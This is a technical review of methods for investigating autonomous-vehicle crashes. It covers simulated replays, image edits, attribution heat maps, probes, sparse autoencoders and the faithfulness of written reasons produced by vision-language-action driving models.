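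A year later, Waymo applied the idea to crashes that did not involve its cars. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed them, mostly from police material, without knowing the study's purpose. The researchers could use 72 of the crashes, and they ran 91 simulations, each replacing one driver with Waymo's software.

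If the original driver was speeding and the software obeys the limit, the simulated car arrives later and may miss the other vehicle by luck. The researchers therefore began by adjusting the car's starting point so that the two would still collide if neither took avoiding action.

In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver who had started the crash by doing something unexpected, such as running a red light, and it avoided every collision. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond. It avoided 32 of those collisions and made four less severe. The remaining three were unchanged, and in all of them another vehicle hit the car the software was driving from behind.

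These results suggest that the human driving was necessary for most of the crashes, but they do not show which aspects of it mattered, because the researchers replaced the whole driver. The study could also reveal little about the software's own faults. Its simulated sensors always performed at their average level, so a rare failure to detect someone would not appear. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that an automated vehicle may cause kinds of crashes that human drivers do not.

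Comparing the software with drivers who had fatal crashes is also a fairly easy test. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, comparing it with a model of an unimpaired driver who always watches the danger. In 16 conflicts based on the Chandler crashes, Waymo's software prevented 12 collisions and the model prevented 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and the model by 84%. The difference of two collisions is small, but the injury risk was lower with the software in every case.

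### Where the replay starts

The starting point chosen for a replay can determine whether the car or a human driver looks more careful. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who had run out from between stopped vehicles near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, while a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph.

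That comparison covers only what happened after she appeared. Waymo's model assumes the same earlier behaviour as the automated car, including its speed. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), the safety researcher Philip Koopman argued that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of the school drop-off and never needed to brake so hard. NHTSA (2026) noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

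A rough calculation supports his point. Braking at a constant rate over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount, here 17² − 6² = 253. A car starting below about 15.9 mph (the square root of 253) would therefore have stopped before reaching her if she had run out the same distance ahead of it. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) places the crash about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone, where the limit was 25 mph. The car was within the limit, but by this calculation it would not have hit her at 15 mph. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

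In June, Waymo (2026) introduced a newer model of a careful driver who can also anticipate danger and avoid a conflict before it begins. This could answer part of Koopman's objection if Waymo starts the replay well before the child appears. It has released research code for non-commercial use, so academics can examine the model, but they would also need the recorded scene to check a particular crash.

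The right moment to intervene also depends on the factor. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) distinguishes causes that still constrain the car from causes that committed it to a manoeuvre and then ended. For example, turning a green light red in the simulation changes nothing if the car has just passed it, but turning it red two seconds earlier might have kept the car out of the junction. *CounterPlay* (2026) chooses the moment automatically. It uses the policy's running estimate of how well its drive will turn out to find an earlier point in a failed drive from which to try a different driving style. The failures in that paper were mostly simulated cars that waited too long, but investigators could search in a similar way for the last point at which a crash was avoidable.

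### Removing the pedestrian from the picture

Engineers can also edit the recorded images. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six publicly released driving policies on 246 scenes from Singapore that had a pedestrian near the car's path. They made one copy of each scene with the pedestrian erased and another with the lighting changed to resemble night, then compared the policies' plans.

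Because the recorded car was often stationary, the researchers also ran each network with its speed input set to 4 or 8 metres per second. This gave 4,428 combinations of scene, policy and speed. In 787 of them, the plan made without the pedestrian in view would have passed within a metre of her. Restoring her to the image should have changed these plans, but only 15 (1.9%) moved by at least half a metre and left her at least half a metre more room on average. The change in lighting, which required no response, moved the plans further on average than the pedestrian did.

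A result like this would be quite strong evidence for a crash investigator. If the plan stays the same when the pedestrian is removed, she was not affecting the network's plan at that moment, whatever its display showed. The test cannot show whether the network failed to detect her or detected her and predicted that she would wait.

The 1.9% figure probably overstates how dangerous these policies are. The test was open-loop and covered only the next 2.5 seconds, so a policy might have responded later as the pedestrian came closer. Also, some of the networks receive several frames in sequence, and frames from a stationary car would contradict a stated speed of 8 metres per second.

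The edits were fairly good. An independent detector found the pedestrian in every original image but in only 8.5% after the researchers erased her. They also pasted patches of artificial road where there was no pedestrian, to check whether the networks were reacting to traces of the editing. These patches had 5% to 17% of the effect of removing a person.

### Finding the part that failed

Some end-to-end systems have components that engineers can test separately. *AgentMoT* (2026) describes one with three pathways for generating a plan and an agent that can choose among them. After a failure in simulation, its developers use logs to determine whether the error lay in the plan, the choice of pathway, another decision by the agent or the execution of a driving skill. They separately record events that originated in the scenario.

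Of 139 training routes, 61 had a recorded failure on at least one pathway. On 32 of those, all three pathways had failed at some point, so switching pathways would not reliably have prevented the failures there. On the other 29, at least one pathway had no recorded failure, so a poor choice of pathway is a plausible cause. Engineers could test this by replaying the drive with a different pathway. With a single network that has no such choices to record, they can change only its inputs or internal signals.

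### Reproducing the crash

A replay is convincing only if it reproduces the original crash when nothing is changed. Vehicles do not have to record their full sensor input, so engineers must estimate the missing data, and a small error may be enough to make the network brake in time in the replay.

They can handle some gaps by trying every plausible value. Where Scanlon and colleagues did not know when a traffic light had turned amber in the Chandler crashes, they tested possible times at half-second intervals and reported the worst result. In the worked example, suppose the records show only that the policy responded between 17 and 19 metres. The car hits the pedestrian throughout that range, so the uncertainty does not affect the conclusion. If the range were 18 to 21 metres, the conclusion would depend on the exact distance.

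Replaying a crash is also difficult because some networks use random numbers to generate their plans, and the timing of messages between programs can vary. In the 2021 study, each simulation ran five times, and no case switched between a crash and a near miss. But when Li and colleagues repeated identical tests of two end-to-end policies, the collision outcome changed in roughly 5% to 10% of runs.

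Suppose a crash happens in 90% of identical reruns. If engineers change one factor and it has no effect, a single rerun will still avoid the crash 10% of the time, but three in a row will all avoid it only once in 1,000 attempts. Engineers can also reuse the same random numbers before and after the change, as Yang and colleagues did for one policy. For engineers to reproduce the random numbers from an actual crash, the vehicle would need to record the seed, a value of a few bytes from which the computer generates them.

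### Simulated images

A policy may respond late in simulation because the images are poor. Current simulators usually rebuild a scene in three dimensions from the recording and render it from the car's new position. The best check is to give the same network real and rendered images of the same moments and compare its outputs. Li and colleagues did this with two end-to-end policies, UniAD and VAD.

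| | Real images | Rendered, on the recorded path | Rendered, 3 m to the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD's detection score (1 is perfect) | 0.380 | 0.265 | 0.242 |
| VAD's detection score | 0.202 | 0.170 | 0.149 |
| Average distance from UniAD's plan on real images | – | 0.41 m | Not reported |
| Average distance from VAD's plan on real images | – | 0.38 m | Not reported |
| Difference in image statistics (FID, lower is better) | – | 16.9 | 25.5 |

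The simulator outperformed its rivals on nearly all of these measures. The best competing FID score on the recorded path was 37.4. But UniAD's detection score still fell by 30% when rendered images replaced real ones, even on the recorded path. An error of 0.4 metres in the plan would not matter if the car stopped 5.5 metres short of the pedestrian, but it could make the difference between a near miss and a collision.

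The researchers also mark each moment of a simulation as trusted or untrusted. For UniAD, a moment is trusted if the car is within 3 metres of the recorded path and has turned less than 10 degrees from its recorded heading. With reactive traffic, 64% of the collisions that were a policy's fault happened at trusted moments, so the images may have caused the other 36%. Even the trusted moments need some caution, because the limits are based on comparing rendered images off the path with rendered images on it, which does not account for the 30% that UniAD had already lost.

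Braking is easier to replay than swerving because a car that brakes in a straight line passes through places where the original cameras recorded the street. Replaying a swerve requires views that the cameras didn't record.

*FlowSim* (2026) avoids rendering images by simulating the signals that a driving network would compute from them. This removes one source of error, but an investigator still needs images to test a change such as the colour of a coat. *Cam2Sim* (2026) converts ordinary driving video into scenes for closed-loop testing, which could help when a crash vehicle recorded little besides video. Its developers found that driving in these scenes resembled the real drive more closely than driving in a conventional simulator did, but they tested only one urban scenario.

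### Reactions that nobody observed

If the car had braked earlier, the people around it might also have behaved differently, and no recording can show how. In the 2021 study, the other party never reacted, which usually made the test harder for Waymo's software because real drivers often brake or swerve before a crash.

Simulators can supply the reactions of other road users, and the best-known test of their realism is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) explains that a simulator produces 32 possible continuations of a real scene and gets a score from 0 to 1, which reflects how probable those continuations make what actually happened. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) lists a learned model, TrajTok, at 0.785 on the 2025 test. SUMO, a widely used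 simulator with handwritten rules, scored 0.653 on the 2024 version, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025).

These scores measure realism in general traffic, so a good score does not show that a simulator can predict what people do in the last second before a crash. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compares generated crashes with real ones, which is more relevant. Its simulator reproduces how drivers brake harder as a collision approaches, whereas the simulated drivers in two competing simulators mostly keep accelerating. But a simulator that matches drivers' average behavior can still be wrong about what a particular driver would do.

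Pedestrians are even harder to simulate. Li and colleagues used recorded crossings to fit their model of when people step into the road, but the recordings contained few cars that yielded, so they assumed how pedestrians respond when a car yields. When the car yields, their simulated pedestrians start to cross earlier in 92% of cases. This is plausible, but it partly reflects that assumption.

Engineers can reduce this problem by running the scene with several plausible pedestrian reactions. In the worked example, a car that responds at 25 metres stops well short of the pedestrian whether she freezes, hurries across or steps back. A car that responds at 19 metres hits her if she freezes but might miss her if she takes one quick step, so the simulation cannot show whether responding at that distance would have prevented the crash.

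## Tracing decisions to inputs and internal states

Engineers who replay a crash with one detail changed might learn that the pedestrian's dark coat delayed the braking, but not whether the network failed to detect her or wrongly predicted her movements. To find out, they have to trace the decision back through the network, either to the pixels that influenced it or to the internal signals between the input and the decision.

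### Dividing a decision among the inputs

Input attribution gives each input number a share of the credit for one output. For a camera image, engineers usually display these shares as a saliency map, or heat map, in which brighter pixels have larger shares. The simplest methods use the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when an input changes very slightly. But the gradient can be zero even for an input that caused the output. For example, if a network is already braking as hard as it can for a pedestrian, making her slightly clearer in the image doesn't change the braking, so the gradient for her pixels is zero.

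Integrated gradients avoids this problem by adding up the gradients along a path from a neutral input, called the baseline, to the real one. Sundararajan and colleagues (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the share of input *i* as

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here *f* is the network's output, *x* is the real input, *x′* is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The shares add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*), the difference between the two outputs. Computers approximate the integral with a sum, and according to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 steps are enough to come within 5% of its value.

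Suppose a toy policy has two inputs, the clarity *c* of a pedestrian in the image and her nearness *n*, each between 0 and 1. It brakes at 7*cn* metres per second squared. If *c* is 0.8 and *n* is 0.5, it brakes at 2.8. With a baseline of zero for both inputs, the gradient for clarity is 7*n*, or 3.5α along the path, and the gradient for nearness is 7*c*, or 5.6α. The shares are

$$\text{IG}_c = 0.8\int_0^1 3.5\alpha\, d\alpha = 1.4 \qquad \text{IG}_n = 0.5\int_0^1 5.6\alpha\, d\alpha = 1.4$$

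Each of the two inputs gets half the credit for the braking. But the policy multiplies them, so it would not brake at all if either were zero, and the equal shares do not show this. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs or the logic of the network.

The result also depends on the baseline. If the baseline has the same nearness but no visible pedestrian, clarity gets the full 2.8 and nearness gets nothing. Both answers are correct because they compare the scene with different baselines.

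Engineers often use a black image as the baseline, which works poorly when a pedestrian wears a dark coat. The formula multiplies each gradient by *x<sub>i</sub>* − *x′<sub>i</sub>*, and for a nearly black pixel that difference is close to zero. The coat would get almost no credit even if the network relied on it heavily, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that the network missed the pedestrian. A better baseline would be the same street with the pedestrian erased, like the images that Yang and colleagues edited.

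Late braking is also difficult to explain because the method is better at showing why a car braked than why it did not. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains that when the baseline's output is near zero, the shares add up to roughly the output itself. In the 1.2 seconds before the car braked, its braking output was also near zero, so the method had almost nothing to divide.

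Sundararajan and colleagues presented integrated gradients as the only method that satisfies certain reasonable conditions. Other researchers found counterexamples to this claim, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) then proved in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that the method is unique under several other sets of conditions. These proofs concern dividing credit consistently among the inputs, and do not guarantee that someone looking at the heat map will understand the decision.

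Researchers at NVIDIA were using heat maps to explain a steering network by 2017. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) traced the decisions of two end-to-end planners, GTRS and iPAD, back to their inputs. They warn that the maps can be deceptive. An internal signal may represent lighting or weather, which has no specific location in the image, or the car's own speed, which is not in the image at all. In GTRS, the image-processing layers also tend to brighten the centre of the map regardless of the scene. The road ahead is usually in the centre, so this error looks like sensible driving.

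Attribution is more reliable for coarse questions, such as whether a sensor matters at all. Motzkus and Bernhard found no measurable gradient from iPAD's prediction to its rear camera, and removing that camera's images left the internal signals they studied unchanged. If a manufacturer's EU application described this camera as affecting the vehicle's behaviour, an authority could disprove that claim with one experiment.

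### Testing whether a heat map depends on the network

A network with random parameters has learned nothing about pedestrians, so if its heat map looks the same as a trained network's, the map cannot explain what the trained network learned. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) used this idea as a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, either in every layer or in one layer at a time, and compared the maps. In a second test, they trained a network on the same images with the labels shuffled.

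Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, produced attribution maps that did not depend on the network's parameters or training data, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). Such maps mostly trace outlines, so they can highlight a pedestrian the network failed to detect.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) complicated this result by showing that the outcome of the random-parameter test depends on the images. It used tasks with a known answer, in which each image showed two objects but only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these tasks. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied the original tests to networks that locate objects, a task closer to driving.

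An approval authority could still ask for the random-parameter test, since it takes little effort and would identify the worst explanations. But passing it shows only that the map depends on the network, and nobody knows what the correct map looks like for an ordinary street scene.

### Braking because the brake light is on

A network can also learn to take the right action for the wrong reason. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with a network that learns from images of the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes, so it is on in nearly every recorded frame that shows braking. The network can therefore reduce its training loss by braking whenever the light is on. On the road, it fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light stays off until the car brakes. An identical network trained with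 the dashboard masked learns to respond to the pedestrian.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause, which makes the driver brake and thereby turns on the brake light. Braking and the light occur together in every recording, and the imitation loss does not distinguish the cause from the effect.

The researchers produced the same problem in the video game Pong by printing the player's previous move on the screen. A network that saw the previous move predicted an expert's recorded moves better but played worse. A car's recent motion can have the same effect as the light, because a car that has been slowing for half a second usually continues to slow. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the game Grand Theft Auto V, which compared a network that received the car's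 recent positions with one that did not. The network with the history predicted recorded driving better, with a perplexity (a measure of error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But it drove only 54% as far as the other network and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied widely.

A developer that tests policies only on recordings could choose the worse driver, because a policy can have low error on recordings and still control poorly in use. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes this pattern. In a safety case, accuracy on recorded driving is therefore weak evidence that a policy brakes for the right reasons.

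A heat map can easily miss that a policy brakes mainly because the car has already been slowing. Suppose a policy's braking, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.9*h* + 0.1*p*. The history *h* is 1 if the car has been slowing, and *p* is 1 if the image shows a pedestrian in its path. In a recorded frame where the driver is already braking for a pedestrian, both are 1 and the policy brakes fully. Integrated gradients attributes 0.9 of the braking to the history and 0.1 to the pedestrian. But the history is not part of the image, so the heat map shows only the pedestrian's 0.1. Most software scales the brightest pixel to full brightness, so the pedestrian looks as bright as she would if the policy relied mainly on her.

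The engineer can find the fault immediately by intervening. If the engineer keeps the pedestrian in the scene and sets *h* to 0, its value when the pedestrian first steps out, the braking falls to 0.1. If the engineer removes the pedestrian and leaves *h* at 1, the car still brakes at 0.9.

In this example, a full list of the shares would also have revealed the problem. Such problems are harder to detect when the right and wrong reasons for a decision both appear in the image. Motzkus and Bernhard found that a signal for a close car ahead influenced GTRS's score for obeying traffic lights, presumably because cars often stop in front of one another at red lights. A heat map that highlighted the stopped car would look reasonable. Someone has to test the network with a red light on an empty road to find out whether it would stop.

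Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, made edits of this kind for SMTS, a planner with a single front camera, changing the image while keeping the car's past motion and route command (straight, left or right) fixed. In one scene, turning a green light red changed the plan from driving on to a full stop. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the planned path.

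The researchers also measured how much each input contributed to variation in the network's final internal signals. The image accounted for 14.3% by itself and another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs. The remaining two thirds came from the route command and past motion alone. These percentages depend on which input values the researchers tested, but they suggest that an investigator who has only the video lacks much of what shaped the plan.

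To repair causal confusion, de Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then search for the subset with which it drives best. They let the network drive using different subsets, or ask an expert what to do in situations where different subsets lead to different actions. Someone must first separate the image into factors. A defect investigator has an easier task, because testing one suspected factor may be enough to establish a root cause.

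### Objects, forecasts and candidate plans

Some end-to-end networks produce readable outputs at stages between the image and the plan. UniAD (2023), one of the policies that Li and colleagues tested in reconstructed scenes, outputs tracked objects, a map, and forecasts of where other road users will go and which areas they will occupy. But its modules pass each other lists of numbers rather than the boxes and labels that people see, so the readable outputs, as with Waymo's embeddings, may not reflect what shaped the plan.

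PARA-Drive (2024) detects objects, forecasts their motion and plans the car's path in parallel from shared signals. Engineers can switch off the readable object and forecast outputs while the car drives, and the planner still works, because a design like this does not use those outputs to determine the plan.

To test whether a plan depends on an intermediate output, engineers have to change the signal that the planner receives. In a network like UniAD, they could delete the numbers that represent a pedestrian, leave the image alone and see whether the plan changes. Deleting the pedestrian's box from the display would not test this, because the planner does not receive the display. If the plan stays the same, the network may have detected the pedestrian, but the planner was not using that detection.

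Candidate plans are stronger evidence, because the network chooses among them by comparing their scores. SMTS proposes 50 paths for the next five seconds and takes the one with the lowest score. GTRS scores every path separately for progress, collisions, traffic lights and other criteria. After a crash, an investigator could check whether any candidate would have braked in time. If none would have, the developer has to repair the part that generates paths. If one would have, the scores show how close it came to being chosen and, in GTRS, which criteria it scored worse on.

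Poor choices are common, at least in SMTS. When Gagvani and colleagues ranked the 50 candidates by how close they were to the path a human had driven, the network's choice ranked about 17th on average.

An investigator also needs to know what each score measures. SMTS scores each path by its predicted distance from the human driver's path, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the path is safe. GTRS's traffic-light score reaches its maximum when there is no traffic light in the scene, so a high score might mean that the light was green or that the network missed a red one. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest scoring violations instead, so that a strong signal corresponds to something in the scene.

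NHTSA requested views of the elements that influenced Waymo's cars near school buses. A developer would answer that request directly by providing candidate plans with their scores. Displaying detected objects would answer it only if the developer has shown that the plan depends on those objects.

### Probes and concept models

When a network doesn't output a fact about the scene in readable form, engineers can train a probe, a small model that predicts that fact from the network's internal signals. A probe for "pedestrian ahead" could help distinguish the two explanations of the hypothetical crash. If it detects the pedestrian from the first frame but the planned path still runs straight, the network probably represented her and went wrong afterwards.

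How much this proves depends on the probe's accuracy. In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied three driving world models, which are networks that predict both how a scene will develop and how the car should act. They trained simple probes to tell red lights from green ones and moving cars from stationary ones. On their larger dataset, the seven methods they compared had average accuracies between 69% and 76%, where guessing would score 50%. They had only 66 test images and worked from approximate copies of the signals, so better probes may be possible.

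Suppose a probe that reads a network's internal signals for pedestrians is right 75% of the time, whether or not someone is there. If the network missed a pedestrian entirely, its signals would resemble those for an empty street, and the probe would still report a person 25% of the time. A positive reading is therefore three times as likely if the network represented the pedestrian as if it missed her, so an investigator who began with even odds would become only 75% confident that the network represented her. Readings from the next few frames would add little because they would tend to share the same errors.

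Finding information with a probe also does not show that the planner used it. To test that, engineers have to change the internal signals and rerun the rest of the network.

Concept bottleneck models avoid this uncertainty because developers make the network compute named concepts, such as "pedestrian ahead" or "red light", and base its decision only on them. Uber's planner depended on its object classes in much the same way. But Tao and colleagues point out that changing a network's design requires retraining it, so this approach cannot explain a network that is already on the road. The decision also cannot draw on information that the named concepts don't capture.

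### Sparse features

A single number inside a network often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the internal signals as a combination of a few features from a larger dictionary:

$$x \approx \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j \qquad \text{with at most } k \text{ of the } z_j \text{ different from zero}$$

In this formula, *x* is the list of internal signals, *d<sub>j</sub>* is the pattern for feature *j*, and *z<sub>j</sub>* is its strength in the current scene. Motzkus and Bernhard used 256 features, with at most 64 active at once. Training needs no labels. People look at the scenes in which a feature is strongest and give it a name, such as "car ahead". Engineers can then raise a feature's strength or set it to zero, and run the rest of the network on the altered signals.

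Three 2026 studies applied this approach to driving.

| | Gagvani and colleagues | Motzkus and Bernhard | Tao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | SMTS | GTRS and iPAD | DriveLaW, DriveWAM and SimWAM |
| Data | Waymo's open dataset for end-to-end driving | NAVSIM, a public driving benchmark | NAVSIM |
| What the features matched | The route command, in 98.3% of scenes | Cars ahead, lane markings and straight roads, among others | Cars, large vehicles, roads and traffic lights, with an average F1 of 0.35 |
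| Effect of changing features | Braking changed in the expected direction 61% of the time | Removing three features from GTRS raised its driving score from 0.496 to 0.593 | The car avoided a collision in two selected scenes |

SMTS receives the route command as an input, so the 98.3% is less impressive than it looks. Tao and colleagues also tested whether single features could locate objects in the image, which is a harder task. The F1 score of 0.35 is fairly low on a scale from 0 to 1. The score falls when a feature misses part of an object or responds outside it.

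Gagvani and colleagues also tested whether the features that respond to a stop sign, a red light or a pedestrian are the ones that make the car brake. They measured how much each feature responded to the edited image and how much the braking changed when they amplified that feature. The correlation between the two was 0.172, so one explained only about 3% of the variation in the other. An investigator who found an active "pedestrian" feature would have little reason to assume it affected the braking.

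The result for GTRS is the most useful in practice, but the table slightly overstates it. The autoencoder copies the signals imperfectly, so inserting it had lowered the driving score from 0.524 to 0.496. The improvement over the original network was about 0.07. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 0.918 to 0.972, while progress fell from 0.638 to 0.538, so the car drove more cautiously.

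Motzkus and Bernhard chose the three features for their influence on the scores, not for what they represented. A developer could repair a policy this way without being able to explain the fault. Such a repair might satisfy a regulator who wants the dangerous behaviour to stop, but not one who has asked for a root cause.

The two collisions that Tao and colleagues prevented are weaker evidence. They searched for changes that worked in those particular scenes, and the changes were about 10 and 2.5 times as large as the original signals. Altering a network that much might change its plan even if the chosen feature had not caused the collision. Their best method also preserved only about 75% of the variation in the signals, and the cause of a crash could be in the part that was lost.

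### What an investigator would need

Engineers can apply nearly all these methods after a crash if they can rerun the network exactly, which requires detailed records of its inputs. For each decision, SMTS takes one image of 512 by 512 pixels, 96 numbers that describe the car's motion over the previous four seconds, and three numbers for the route command, about 0.8 megabytes in total. The route command is easy to overlook, and the recorder data described in section 4 do not include it, but engineers could not reliably reproduce the decision without it.

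Storing the internal signals takes far more space. Tao and colleagues needed 49.8 gigabytes to store signals from three layers in each of three networks for 900 scenes, or about 6 megabytes per layer per scene. At that rate, a 30-layer network making ten decisions per second would produce 26 gigabytes in 14 seconds. This is about four times the uncompressed input from the eight cameras in section 4, which is another reason to recompute the signals instead of storing them.

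| Method | Regulatory question | Records from the vehicle | Material from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input attribution | Which sensors or parts of the image affected the plan? | Full input, and any memory carried forward | The exact network |
| Changing one input | Did the suspected factor cause the late response? | The same, with past motion and route command | The exact network, and checks on the quality of the edits |
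| Objects and forecasts | What had the system detected and predicted? | Logged outputs with precise times | A description of which signals reach the planner |
| Candidate plans | Did the system have a safer option, and why did it reject it? | Every candidate and score, about 1.1 MB for 14 seconds of SMTS | The meaning of each score |
| Probes | Did the internal signals represent the pedestrian? | Full input and memory | The exact network, labelled recordings, and the probe's error rate |
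| Sparse features | Which internal signals affected the plan, and does changing them repair the fault? | Full input and memory | The exact network, the feature dictionary, and tests on other scenes |

The last column may be the harder one to fill, because only the developer can supply it.

### The prospects for a complete account

Much of this work adapts tools from research on language and image models, where two leading teams have become less ambitious. The interpretability team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into components. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult. The team now concentrates on safety work that is likely to be useful immediately or within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar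 change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Regulators should therefore not expect carmakers to fully explain how a driving network works. But one of the Anthropic team's new priorities is finding the root causes of specific unwanted behaviour, which is much closer to what a defect investigator needs.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that most individual neurons are understandable without a sparse autoencoder. Researchers could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of one early image network. The share rose to at least 99% after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. If the same is true of driving networks, investigators could study the neurons directly and avoid the errors in a sparse autoencoder's approximation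 of their activity. But the essay is based on image and language models, and Cammarata presents the idea as a working hypothesis.

Another approach translates internal signals into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe a language model's signals in words and another to reconstruct the signals from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward faithful descriptions. Lindsey reports progress with such tools but does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Both models also start as copies of the language model under study, so developers could not apply the method directly to a driving network that contains no language model.

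## Written reasons produced by driving models

Some driving networks contain a language model and can output a sentence such as "slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk" along with the planned path. Researchers call them vision-language-action models because they take in images and produce both text and driving actions. An investigator can read the sentence without a heat map or a list of internal features. How the developer has connected the text to the path partly determines whether the sentence describes what produced the path.

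### Words after, beside or before the path

The simplest arrangement uses one model to drive and another to describe what the car did. The second model generates captions from the video without access to the driving network's internal signals, so its captions are informed guesses, like a passenger's account of why the driver braked. LINGO-1, which the British developer Wayve released in 2023, was a captioning model of this kind.

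A single model can also produce both the path and the commentary. Automotive World's *Driving with Language* presents Wayve's next model, LINGO-2, as the first vision-language-action model a developer tested on public roads. According to IoT World Today's *Language Model Enhances Road Navigation, Provides Commentary*, LINGO-2's language model receives the camera images, speed and route, predicts a path, and then produces commentary, so the commentary cannot have caused the path it accompanies. In *SimLingo*, Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a joint model to keep its language consistent with its driving, because its answers could otherwise contradict its behaviour. But language can be consistent with driving without influencing it. According to the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), some models compute text and path from the same visual signals without using the text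 to plan.

Other models write their reasoning first and then plan from it. NVIDIA's Alpamayo, which section 1 mentioned as an end-to-end system, works this way. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes each decision as a sequence:

$$[\,o_{\text{image}},\; o_{\text{egomotion}},\; \text{Reason},\; \tau\,]$$

The sequence starts with the camera images and the car's recent motion. The model then generates the reason, usually one sentence, and finally the path τ, which consists of 64 positions a tenth of a second apart. Each item can depend on everything before it, so the path can depend on the reason but also directly on the images. The part of the model that generates the path has access, in every layer, to the internal signals for the images, the past motion and the text (*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, 2026), but the design doesn't force it to use the text.

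### Where the reasons come from

A model learns to write reasons from examples, and for many years those examples came from people who had not been driving. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018) introduced BDD-X, a dataset of 6,984 videos with 77 hours of driving and more than 26,000 annotations. The researchers hired online workers who knew US driving rules and asked them to imagine being driving instructors and write down what the car did and why. One justification, reproduced in *Explanation for Trajectory Planning using Multi-modal Large Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2024), is "because the school bus in front of it is stopping".

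*X-Blocks* (2026) notes that people were driving the cars in the BDD-X videos. The annotators had only the footage, so when a driver's real reason was not visible, they had to give a different one based on what they could see. A model trained on such examples learns to write reasons that an observer would find plausible. BDD-X is still a standard benchmark, and later models such as ADAPT and DriveGPT4 used it.

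S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Wayve unveils AI model Lingo-1 open-loop driving commentator* reports that Wayve trained LINGO-1 on commentary its expert drivers gave while driving. These drivers knew their own reasons, but a network that imitates their driving may brake for different ones.

NVIDIA found that many of the reasons in the earlier datasets were vague, such as advice to be cautious, or named irrelevant conditions such as sunny weather. It also found that some labellers had seen the whole clip, so they could explain a decision by events that came after it. NVIDIA's own "Chain of Causation" labels each link one driving decision to evidence visible at the time. The company produced them using both automatic labelling and human work.

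Automatic labels of causes need careful checking. For *CausalDriveBench*, a leading language model identified which objects were influencing the car in 3,189 scenes, and human reviewers had to correct 46% of the results. The model's most common error was to name something as a cause when the reviewers considered it irrelevant. NVIDIA's procedure is different, so its error rate may be much lower.

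### Reported effects on driving

NVIDIA started with Cosmos-Reason, a model already trained on 3.7 million questions and answers about images and video. It trained the model further on the new labels, then used reinforcement learning to reward good reasoning, agreement between the reasoning and the path, and the quality of the path. Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that outputs only a path. In closed-loop simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. The reinforcement learning stage raised agreement between reasoning and action by 37%, and it raised the score another AI model gave for reasoning quality by 45%.

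These gains are substantial, but they do not establish that the car plans from its sentences. Learning to write reasons may improve the network's internal signals, which would improve the planned path even if the trained network did not use the text. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* warns that a faster model could keep the better driving while losing the faithful reasoning. Song and colleagues found in an earlier experiment that planning stayed strong without any written reasoning, and suggested that the reasoning was a by-product.

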